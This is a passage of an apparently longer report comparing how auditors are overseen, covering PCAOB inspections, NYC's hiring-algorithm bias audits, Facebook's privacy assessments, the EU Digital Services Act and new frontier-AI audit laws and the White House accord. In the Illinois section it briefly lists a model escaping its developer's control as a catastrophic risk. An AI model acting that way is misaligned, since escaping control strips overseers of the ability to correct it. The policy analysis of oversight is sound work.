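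It is hard to tell from the inspectors' own figures whether inspection has improved audits. Deficiency rates at the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) fell slowly during the 2010s and then rose sharply again around 2020, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*. Auditors may have got better and then worse, or inspectors may have changed how strictly they judged them.

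Better evidence comes from countries that refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Auditors there who worked for US-listed companies followed the same standards as other foreign auditors but could not be inspected. Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, but these gaps appeared only after inspections began, which is fairly persuasive evidence that inspection access made a difference.

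### A deficiency rate of 8%

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection results for the six largest firms. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
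| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the profession, also sees meaningful progress, though its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that the findings aren't a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

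Kramer doubts that the auditors improved this much. If earlier trends had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been between 14% and 17%. He calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the fall from 20% to 8% was random. He also noticed that the reports on Deloitte and KPMG are dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22, although all four had the same date the year before. Firms can challenge a draft before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final version, so Kramer suspects that some got findings removed. He admits that this is speculation, and the law prevents the PCAOB from revealing what happened.

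The 8% figure could come from better audits or more lenient inspectors. If a fifth of the inspected audits had still been deficient in 2025, reporting only two in five of the deficient ones would also have produced 8%. Inspectors could have had a similar effect by changing which audits they selected, and Kramer's calculation of chance doesn't rule that out.

At least part of the improvement is probably real. George Botic, then the acting chairman, said in September 2025 that preliminary results showed a decrease, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). Most of the present board had not yet taken office. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, but proportionally less than the Big Four. That gap is consistent with special treatment of the largest firms, but also with those firms having spent more on improving.

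Client companies can find out more than the public can. Audit firms can tell a client's audit committee about confidential findings, and Kramer suggests that committees ask how the draft inspection report differed from the published one. Some committees don't receive the published report automatically. In CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board’s credibility problem*, a speaker named Goldman says he has to request inspection reports, and Logothetis welcomes his proposal to require firms to provide them every year.

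### The new board

The SEC replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members in January 2026. Logothetis, the new chairman, had spent forty years at EY (SEC, 2026). That experience is useful in a regulator, but he now oversees inspections of his old firm, whose deficiency rate fell the most. The SEC's chief accountant is also a former EY partner. Kramer wants confirmation that neither man took part in any decision to change EY's report.

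The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million in 2026. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But the board still uses its powers. In November it revoked the registrations of 97 audit firms, which O'Bannon (2026), in *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*, calls the largest mass revocation in its history. In September a federal court had ruled in its favour in a case that two anonymous auditors brought over disciplinary proceedings. Plotnick (2026) describes the dispute in *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*.

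Logothetis wants inspections to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and to use individual audits to check how that system works in practice. He argues that a small, non-statistical sample of audits is a poor guide to a whole firm and that bad audits usually have a common cause. But the law keeps criticisms of quality control secret for at least 12 months. He says he doesn't intend to move findings into less visible parts of the reports.

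One of his own examples is also a good argument for reading many individual files. Before the cable company Adelphia collapsed in 2002, its auditor's system had worked on paper, correctly flagging the company as a risky client and assigning an extra partner to review the work. Regulators alleged that the review did little to change the result.

### When the client pays

Mortgage ratings before 2008 and company audits since 2002 are alike in that the party being assessed pays, but they differ in most other respects.

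| | Ratings of mortgage securities before 2008 | Audits of US listed companies since 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The bank selling the securities | A committee of independent directors |
| Who pays | The bank, usually out of the deal | The company |
| Who sets the scope | The bank and the agency | The law and PCAOB standards |
| What the examiner can see | Mostly data from the bank | The company's books, records and staff |
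| Who decides what the public sees | The bank, by choosing which agency to hire | The law, which requires the company to file the auditor's opinion |
| How investors get a hearing | They could refuse to buy | They can sue, and usually vote on the choice of auditor |
| Who checks the examiner | Almost nobody | The PCAOB |

An audit can still have value when the client pays for it. An auditor who skips a required step breaks a written standard, an inspector may find the omission, and investors may sue if the accounts turn out to be false. A rating agency that relaxed its model before 2008 broke no comparable standard, and agencies argued in court that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech.

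The comparison isn't entirely fair to the agencies, because accounts mostly describe the past and ratings predict the future. It is easier to prove that a company didn't have the cash it claimed than that a forecast was careless. A claim that an AI developer followed its own testing rules is like company accounts, while a claim that its next model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is more like a rating. Auditing standards would help more with the first kind of claim, and some people have proposed a board to write them.

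Even with standards, lawsuits and inspections, auditors fail often. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that the PCAOB found problems in 39% of the audits it inspected in 2024, and in about half of the inspected audits by eight mid-sized firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives a figure of 66% for audits of brokerage firms inspected in 2025. Inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but these figures are high for an industry that has been inspected for more than twenty years.

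Some failures had causes that a different payer wouldn't have removed. The accounting firm Marcum took on many special purpose acquisition companies, shells that raise money to buy another business. According to Logothetis, regulators alleged that Marcum grew faster than its capacity to do the work, and that this led to poor supervision and documentation. A central fund could have given Marcum too many clients just as easily, unless someone had capped the number, as Gujarat did for its audit teams.

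Wirecard, a German payments company, is a harder case for defenders of client-paid audits. It collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. Checking that a client's money is in the bank is one of an auditor's most basic tasks, yet EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade, under professional standards and German audit oversight.

Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through people the firm had hired from the PCAOB, and reworked some of the files before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Logothetis wants to keep inspections unpredictable, but he also wants to use firms' own internal assessments to identify risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). A firm that supplies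 those assessments will have a better idea of where inspectors will look.

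## Audits of hiring software and online platforms

Congress requires American listed companies to have their accounts audited, and it set up a board to inspect the auditors. Lawmakers have since required audits of hiring software and online platforms, but mostly without providing for anyone to inspect the auditors. The companies still choose and pay their auditors, much as they do when no law requires an audit.

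### HireVue's voluntary audit

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants. Candidates answer questions on a webcam and play short games, and algorithms score them on qualities such as adaptability and dependability. In 2020 the company hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote a well-known book on harmful algorithms. ORCAA examined one use of one product, a set of ready-made tests for people at the start of their careers. In that use, the highest-scoring candidates go on to an in-person interview, the lowest-scoring are rejected, and a human reviews the rest.

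ORCAA wrote in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that the HireVue tests it audited "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue (2021) quoted this in a press release and called the audited product "a representative use case". But ORCAA had written that the case was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business. It had encouraged the company to pick a challenging case, because hard cases teach more, and had not examined the tests that HireVue builds for individual customers. HireVue told The Markup, in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), that it had worked with ORCAA to choose a representative case, which overlapped substantially with the tests most candidates take. Even if that is right, someone who read only the press release could easily have assumed that the result for one product applied to the whole company.

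ORCAA called the audit an extended conversation. It interviewed HireVue's staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then reviewed documents and met the company's experts. Few of the audits in other industries consulted the affected groups this much. ORCAA also wrote that the software accurately predicts the scores trained human reviewers would give, but published no figures to support this. It relied on HireVue's own statements about data security and about which of the promised improvements were finished. A HireVue executive told HR Brew, in *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), that the company had not limited ORCAA's access to information in any way. If so, the audit's limits came from what the two firms had agreed to examine.

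ORCAA's audit found a problem with the videos that HireVue's software set aside for a human to score because they contained too little to analyse. About 5% of videos were set aside, but the rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue responded by letting the algorithm score those answers too, which closed the gap. ORCAA doesn't say whether these candidates did better or worse as a result.

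On the day it released the audit, HireVue announced that it had stopped using visual analysis, such as how a candidate's face moves, in new tests. Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*, presents this as a separate decision based on the company's own research. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* confirms that HireVue made the decision before the audit, and reports that Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution fellow, thought the company had mischaracterised the results to get favourable press. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a firm that monitors software for bias, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's careful analysis into marketing undermined the whole field. However, critics were able to compare HireVue's description of the audit with ORCAA's only because HireVue put the full report on its website.

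### The yearly bias audit in New York

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues. An employer can't use an automated tool to help choose people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

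The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 1,000 white and 800 Black candidates apply for a job, and the tool advances 300 white and 216 Black candidates. The selection rates are 30% and 27%. Dividing each group's rate by the highest rate gives an impact ratio of 1 for white candidates and 0.9 for Black candidates. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a discriminatory effect, but this rule of thumb doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law.

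For tools that give candidates a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Even a correct audit can miss a large difference in who gets interviews, so a female applicant may learn very little from it about her chances. If 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the rate men do.

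The city sets no minimum ratio. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that an employer doesn't have to act on a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply and may require the employer to act, but the audit law itself requires only that it publish the numbers.

Employers hire their own auditors, and the department keeps no list of approved ones. An auditor can't work for the employer or the software's vendor, have a material financial interest in either company, or have helped develop or use the tool. The prospect of repeat business from the same client doesn't count as such an interest. Vendors can also arrange audits of their own products, as HireVue did from January 2023, and their customers can rely on the results under certain conditions.

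### Employers who decide that the law doesn't apply

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit this to cases where an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies judge for themselves whether their use meets this definition. Two employers could use the same software and disagree about whether the law applies.

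ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that some companies preparing audits dropped them after New York City published its final rules in April 2023. The companies said humans were involved enough in the decision. That may have been true, but an employer would have an additional reason to believe it if a draft audit had produced unfavorable results.

Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, just under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. They called this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit might be ignoring the law, might have decided its software isn't covered, or might not use such software.

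Publishing an audit can also cost an employer more than not publishing one. A low impact ratio on a company's own website could help a rejected candidate to sue. The fine for using a tool without an audit is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year for a single tool, and an employer pays it only if the city discovers the violation. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no enforcement action in roughly the law's first two years. The published audits therefore probably show better results than audits of all the tools in use would.

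### What the auditors said

*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) is based on interviews, held between July and December 2023, with 16 auditors and other specialists who worked with the law. Most approved of its aims but thought the law itself badly flawed. Several had found it hard to get data. The law puts duties on employers, but the vendor often holds the records, and some vendors cited trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements as reasons not to share them. One auditor said he had to be aggressive with a vendor to get what he needed.

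The same auditor said that the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, so a dishonest firm "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". He added that his own firm would never do so. Other auditors described employers who had no record of candidates' race or sex. Some auditors then guessed these from names, which the rules forbid. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. An audit based on that assumption could hardly reveal that the tool favoured men.

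The interviewees also disagreed about what independence requires. A few early audits were done inside the employer, on the theory that another department was independent enough. Some auditors advised their clients on improving their results, while others thought that an auditor should only assess. Two pointed out that the law on company accounts forbids auditors to sell many such services to the clients they audit. Two interviewees said, however, that broader consulting on responsible use of AI paid better than help with the audit alone.

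Advice can do some good. One interviewee said the audits had led clients to document how their software worked and discuss its risks. A client who fixes a biased tool also helps more candidates than one who only publishes a table. But a consultant who helped design the fix will find it awkward to report a year later that it failed.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and by November 2024 had found 44 reports, covering 116 audits by 11 known auditors. The city keeps no public collection of the reports. Some employers had replaced the first year's report with the second at the same web address.

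Many of the results are less favorable than one might expect from auditors chosen by the employers. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In an earlier, smaller set, Wright and colleagues found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because an audit report contains many ratios. If a report had 30 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of being low, the chance of at least one low ratio would be 71%. Because the law fixes the formula and requires the employer to publish the result, an auditor has less room to soften it than one who writes an opinion.

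The leeway in these audits is mostly in the choice of data. About 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules permit when an employer has too few real records. In some of these, the auditor had generated the candidates' scores at random. Random scores give every group roughly the same result however biased the real tool may be, so such an audit can't verify whether the tool is biased.

Missing information is a problem in the more careful audits too. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some candidates was unknown, and several had more unknown candidates than known ones. In the earlier example, the ratio for Black candidates was 0.9. If there were also 200 candidates of unknown race, and all of them were Black and rejected by the tool, the selection rate for Black candidates would be 216 out of 1,000 and the ratio would fall to 0.72. If the tool had advanced all 200 instead, the ratio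 would rise to 1.39. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many candidates were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. They consider such extreme cases unlikely, and when they assumed that the unknown candidates had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Readers often can't tell whose candidates an audit covers. JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington all posted DCI Consulting's audits of HireVue's tools, and some of the results appear to come from the same analysis. The rules let employers pool their records, so an audit posted by JetBlue may mainly cover people who applied elsewhere. Employers also set different cut-off scores, so a tool that is fair at one company can be unfair at another.

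The researchers found 2024 successors to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and almost all of these came from the same auditor. Employers may just prefer a firm that already has their data. More worryingly, one auditor declared that tools "passed" even when the audit lacked demographic data for the vast majority of candidates. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool on anything.

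### The review of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

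Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the data and methods, public posting and the auditors' independence. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. If all 17 potential violations were real, the department had caught about 6% of them. The department took the companies' names from researchers' lists of employers that had published something, so its check could not find employers that had posted nothing.

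The department relied mainly on complaints but received few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline and posed as complainants, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Candidates are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them, and they are least likely to know when an employer has posted no notice.

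The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to look for them. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, monitor whether employers renew their audits and consult the city's technology office. It refused to investigate why there were so few complaints, to search for offenders without waiting for complaints, or to pursue all the potential violations that the Comptroller had found. The first refusal is the hardest to defend, since the low number could mean either that employers obey the law or that complaints do not reach the department.

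### Facebook's privacy assessments

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had tried a different kind of compulsory audit more than a decade earlier. In a 2011 settlement with the FTC, Facebook agreed to have an outside firm assess its privacy practices every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, according to the Daily Herald.

PwC concluded that, in the two years to 11 February 2017, Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to provide reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. During that period, Facebook learned that an app developer had sold the data of millions of users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. EPIC (2018), a privacy campaign group that obtained PwC's report through a public records request, puts the total at 87 million people.

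According to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), the app gathered the data in 2014, when Facebook still allowed apps to do this, and Facebook learned of the sale in late 2015. The period covered by PwC's report therefore began after the data was gathered but included Facebook's discovery of the sale. 9to5Mac reports that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale or was required to.

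PwC could have done what it was hired to do and still reached this conclusion. It based its 2013 opinion on the privacy programme as Facebook's management had described it in a written assertion. A letter to the FTC that EPIC published defines the programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. In its later assessment, PwC (2018) again tested the controls that Facebook had put in place, by asking questions, observing procedures and inspecting documents.

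Suppose a company lists a control for approving new apps but none for finding out what developers do with the data afterwards. The assessor can test every control on the list, find that they all work and truthfully give a clean opinion while developers sell the data. The opinion would be good evidence that the company did what it said, but not that users' data was safe, because nobody had checked whether the list was missing any controls. The public can't check how far this applies to Facebook, because much of what PwC examined is redacted from the published version of its 54-page report.

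A company can also comply fully with a bad policy. In 2014 Facebook's own policy allowed apps to collect the data, so an assessor who checked the company against that policy would have found no violation in the collection.

FTC staff did notice a gap in the scope of PwC's 2015 report. In emails that EPIC obtained, they complained that it did not show whether and how Facebook had dealt with the effect of its acquisitions on its privacy programme, and they had similar concerns about the 2017 report. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to protect privacy on the cheap.

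The FTC reopened its investigation in March 2018. Its 2019 settlement with Facebook included a $5 billion penalty, required assessors to gather and test evidence themselves, and barred them from relying primarily on management's assertions. These requirements addressed the weakness in the earlier assessments, and Facebook still paid for the work.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) groups this requirement with New York's as part of a wider move by legislators towards compulsory audits of algorithms. The European requirement is much broader. Under Article 37, the auditor checks whether the platform meets its legal duties, including handling reports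 of illegal content, keeping a public archive of advertisements and assessing the risks its service creates for society.

The platform chooses and pays the audit firm. It must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The same right would have helped the New York auditors who had to argue with vendors. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it won't and what it will do instead.

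Article 37 has three specific rules on independence. The audit firm can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell it any for the next 12. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The first rule would stop the practice that divided the auditors in New York, because a firm would have to choose between helping a platform prepare for its audit and carrying it out.

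The rules do less to address an auditor's wish to be rehired. A firm charging €1 million per audit would lose up to €9 million in later fees if the platform replaced it after a harsh opinion in its first year. None of the three rules treats this as a conflict of interest. Article 37 also doesn't require platforms to disclose recent disagreements with an auditor they replace, as American rules require of listed companies.

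The publication rules are stricter than they were for Facebook's privacy assessments. The platform must send the full audit report to regulators and publish a version within three months of receiving it. The public version can omit confidential information and details that would endanger security or harm users, but the platform must explain the omissions to the regulators.

| | New York's Local Law 144 | Facebook's 2011 settlement | Digital Services Act |
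|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer or the vendor | Facebook | The platform |
| Who pays | The employer or the vendor | Facebook | The platform |
| Who sets the scope | The city sets the formula, and the employer decides whether the law applies | The settlement, but Facebook described the programme to be tested | The Act |
| What the auditor can see | Whatever data the employer and vendor hand over | Controls and documents that Facebook made available | All relevant data and premises |
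| What the public sees | A summary on the employer's website | A redacted copy, released by the FTC | The report, with cuts that regulators can inspect |
| Whether affected people get a hearing | Not required | No formal role | The auditor can consult outsiders and must list them |
| Who checks the auditor | The city, mostly after complaints | FTC staff, by reading the reports | Regulators read the reports, but nobody routinely repeats the audit |

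The European Commission can investigate a platform itself and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Its decisions can serve as occasional checks on the audits. If an auditor gave a positive opinion on a platform's advertising archive and the Commission then found that the archive had broken the law in the same period, the auditor would have passed a false claim, unless the two agreed on the facts and disagreed about what the law requires. A platform can also change its archive between the audit and the investigation, which would make the findings harder to compare. The Commission also picks cases in which it already suspects a violation, so the share of positive opinions it overturns would be a poor guide to the many it never examines. To estimate how often auditors wrongly pass a platform, the Commission would have to recheck a random sample of their positive opinions, as the researchers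 in Gujarat did with a fifth of the pollution readings.

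## What laws and the White House accord require of outside auditors

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of companies that build frontier models. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, contrasts this with earlier laws in California, New York and the EU, which generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. The briefing calls the change a move to verification. The terms of the audits will determine whether they verify anything or only reassure.

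### The yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year from January 1, 2028, if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From that date, they must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic under the act if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act counts only certain causes, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

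The framework must address ten subjects, but the developer sets its own danger thresholds and chooses its precautions. Suppose a company promises to add safeguards to any model that scores above 80% on a test of biological knowledge. An auditor who confirms that the company ran the test and kept its promise can truthfully report compliance, even if models become dangerous at 50%. Facebook's early privacy assessments had the same weakness, because PwC tested the controls that Facebook had listed.

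Another clause could lead auditors to examine much more. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and auditors have to check compliance with the section of the act that contains it. If a company publicly claims that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, an auditor could ask whether the internal evidence supports this, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. However, the clause exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The act also doesn't make clear how deeply auditors have to look, so a cautious auditor might only compare the framework with the company's records.

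The required audit also doesn't cover the section of the act that requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An auditor would check whether the company followed its own procedures for handling incidents, because the framework has to describe them. But the auditor has no duty to look for incidents the company failed to report to the state.

### Independence and access in Illinois

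The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so a court may have to decide whether the term covers a large business partnership such as the one between Anthropic and Accenture, which owns the evaluator Faculty.

The act sets no limit on how many years an auditor can keep the same client, and it doesn't specifically forbid auditors from selling consulting to that client. It also doesn't require a company to explain why it changed auditors. A developer that expected a harsh report could in principle dismiss the auditor before receiving it and hire another, and the public would see only the second auditor's report. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which might bring in stricter rules from accounting, but the act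 doesn't name any.

Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. This is more access than most testers get before a release. The developer can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act mentions materials but not staff or models, so an auditor who wants to interview engineers or query an unreleased model may have to argue that the right of access covers them.

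Employees may also hesitate to talk to an auditor. The act forbids retaliation against staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents if they tell the state, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger, but it doesn't mention telling outside auditors. That omission is significant after OpenAI's dismissals in October, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies.

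### Who reads the Illinois report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Readers should therefore be able to tell an auditor who spent months on the company's records from one who read the framework and interviewed a manager.

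The developer redacts the report itself, and the state agency and the attorney general receive the same redacted version as everyone else. They can request access to the report, but that access is also subject to redactions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, regulators get the full report. Illinois exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit. But an official who doesn't already suspect a problem is unlikely to notice that a company has redacted too much.

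The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The act has no penalty for an auditor who approves a false claim, and it doesn't assign anyone to repeat audits to check for such claims.

### California's two laws on auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring any company to hire one. *SB 813* (2026), as posted on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how AI auditors can qualify as "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), meaning auditors the agency has recognised as experts in assessing AI risks. The press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial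 Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

An IVO can charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The agency must consider whether the IVO is free of the company's control and how it handles conflicts of interest. It must also develop procedures for suspending IVOs or ending their designation, for reasons that include misleading audit reports, poor record-keeping and weak cybersecurity.

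Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. It doesn't have to report what it found at any AI company, so Californians might not learn whether a developer passed.

The other law creates a register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, auditors must register before they audit the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

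Registered auditors can't review systems that they helped to design or run. They also can't staff an audit with anyone who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. The auditor's staff can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have banned them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, which would have been a stronger safeguard against auditors going easy on a future employer. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

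The auditor must tell the company what it could not assess and where it lacked evidence or access. Readers of a clean report most need this warning, but AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. A developer could announce that it had passed an audit without disclosing that evidence was missing.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Outsiders will rarely have grounds to complain if they can't read the audit reports. The auditor's employees are more likely to know about misconduct, and AB 1405 protects them if they disclose it to the state.

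MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed both California laws and the Illinois law. The software association BSA objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. Its concern about conflicting rules is fair, but AI companies are already commissioning outside assessments, and waiting for a finished standard would leave those assessments without state oversight.

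### New York and the European code

New York considered mandatory audits before Illinois did. As introduced, its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, would have required large developers to hire third-party auditors and send yearly reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul then persuaded legislators to rewrite the bill based on a California law, SB 53.

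Neither SB 53 nor the rewritten RAISE Act requires audits. Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York law therefore sets none of the auditor's terms that the seven questions cover. But developers have to publish their Illinois audits online, so New Yorkers can read them too.

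The EU relies partly on a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show they comply with its AI Act. Meta refused to sign it that year. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most advanced models for serious risks, in addition to their own tests. The developer picks the evaluators, and the results go to the European Commission's AI Office.

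A developer does not need an outside evaluator if its new model is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as a model that has already gone through the full assessment. It also does not need one if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for safe models depends on the developer's own judgement of safety, which is what an outside evaluator would test. The exception for failed searches is easier to defend, because so few organisations can do this work. But evaluators might also turn a developer down because it offers too little time or access, and the developer could then claim the exception. Unlike officials in Illinois, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, so it could repeat an outside evaluator's tests.

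### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. A team inside the company should check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should then examine the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

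The accord has no legal force. According to the National Law Review, it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervising it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The signatories did accept that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense.

The accord leaves nearly everything about the auditor undecided. The National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies, what counts as independence, how the auditor should test the controls, or whether anyone will publish the results. The accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may write the rules for their own audits.

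OpenAI's four pilots and METR's access at Anthropic could both count as the third layer, but so could a short review by a consulting firm that reports only to the board. The accord doesn't require companies to announce whom they have hired, so if Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has hired a strict auditor or none at all.

The accord covers models during training, a period that pre-release tests often miss. An auditor who examined the controls in place during training could find problems before customers used the model, although the accord doesn't guarantee that the public would hear about those problems.

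| | Illinois | California's two laws | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit | Not stated, which leaves it to the company |
| Who pays | The developer, whatever the result | The company can pay, whatever the result | Not stated |
| Who sets the scope | The act, but the developer writes the framework | Mostly the company and the auditor | The accord in outline, the companies in detail |
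| What the auditor can see | All materials reasonably necessary | Whatever the company provides, but the auditor must record gaps | Not stated |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The auditor's qualifications and methods | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
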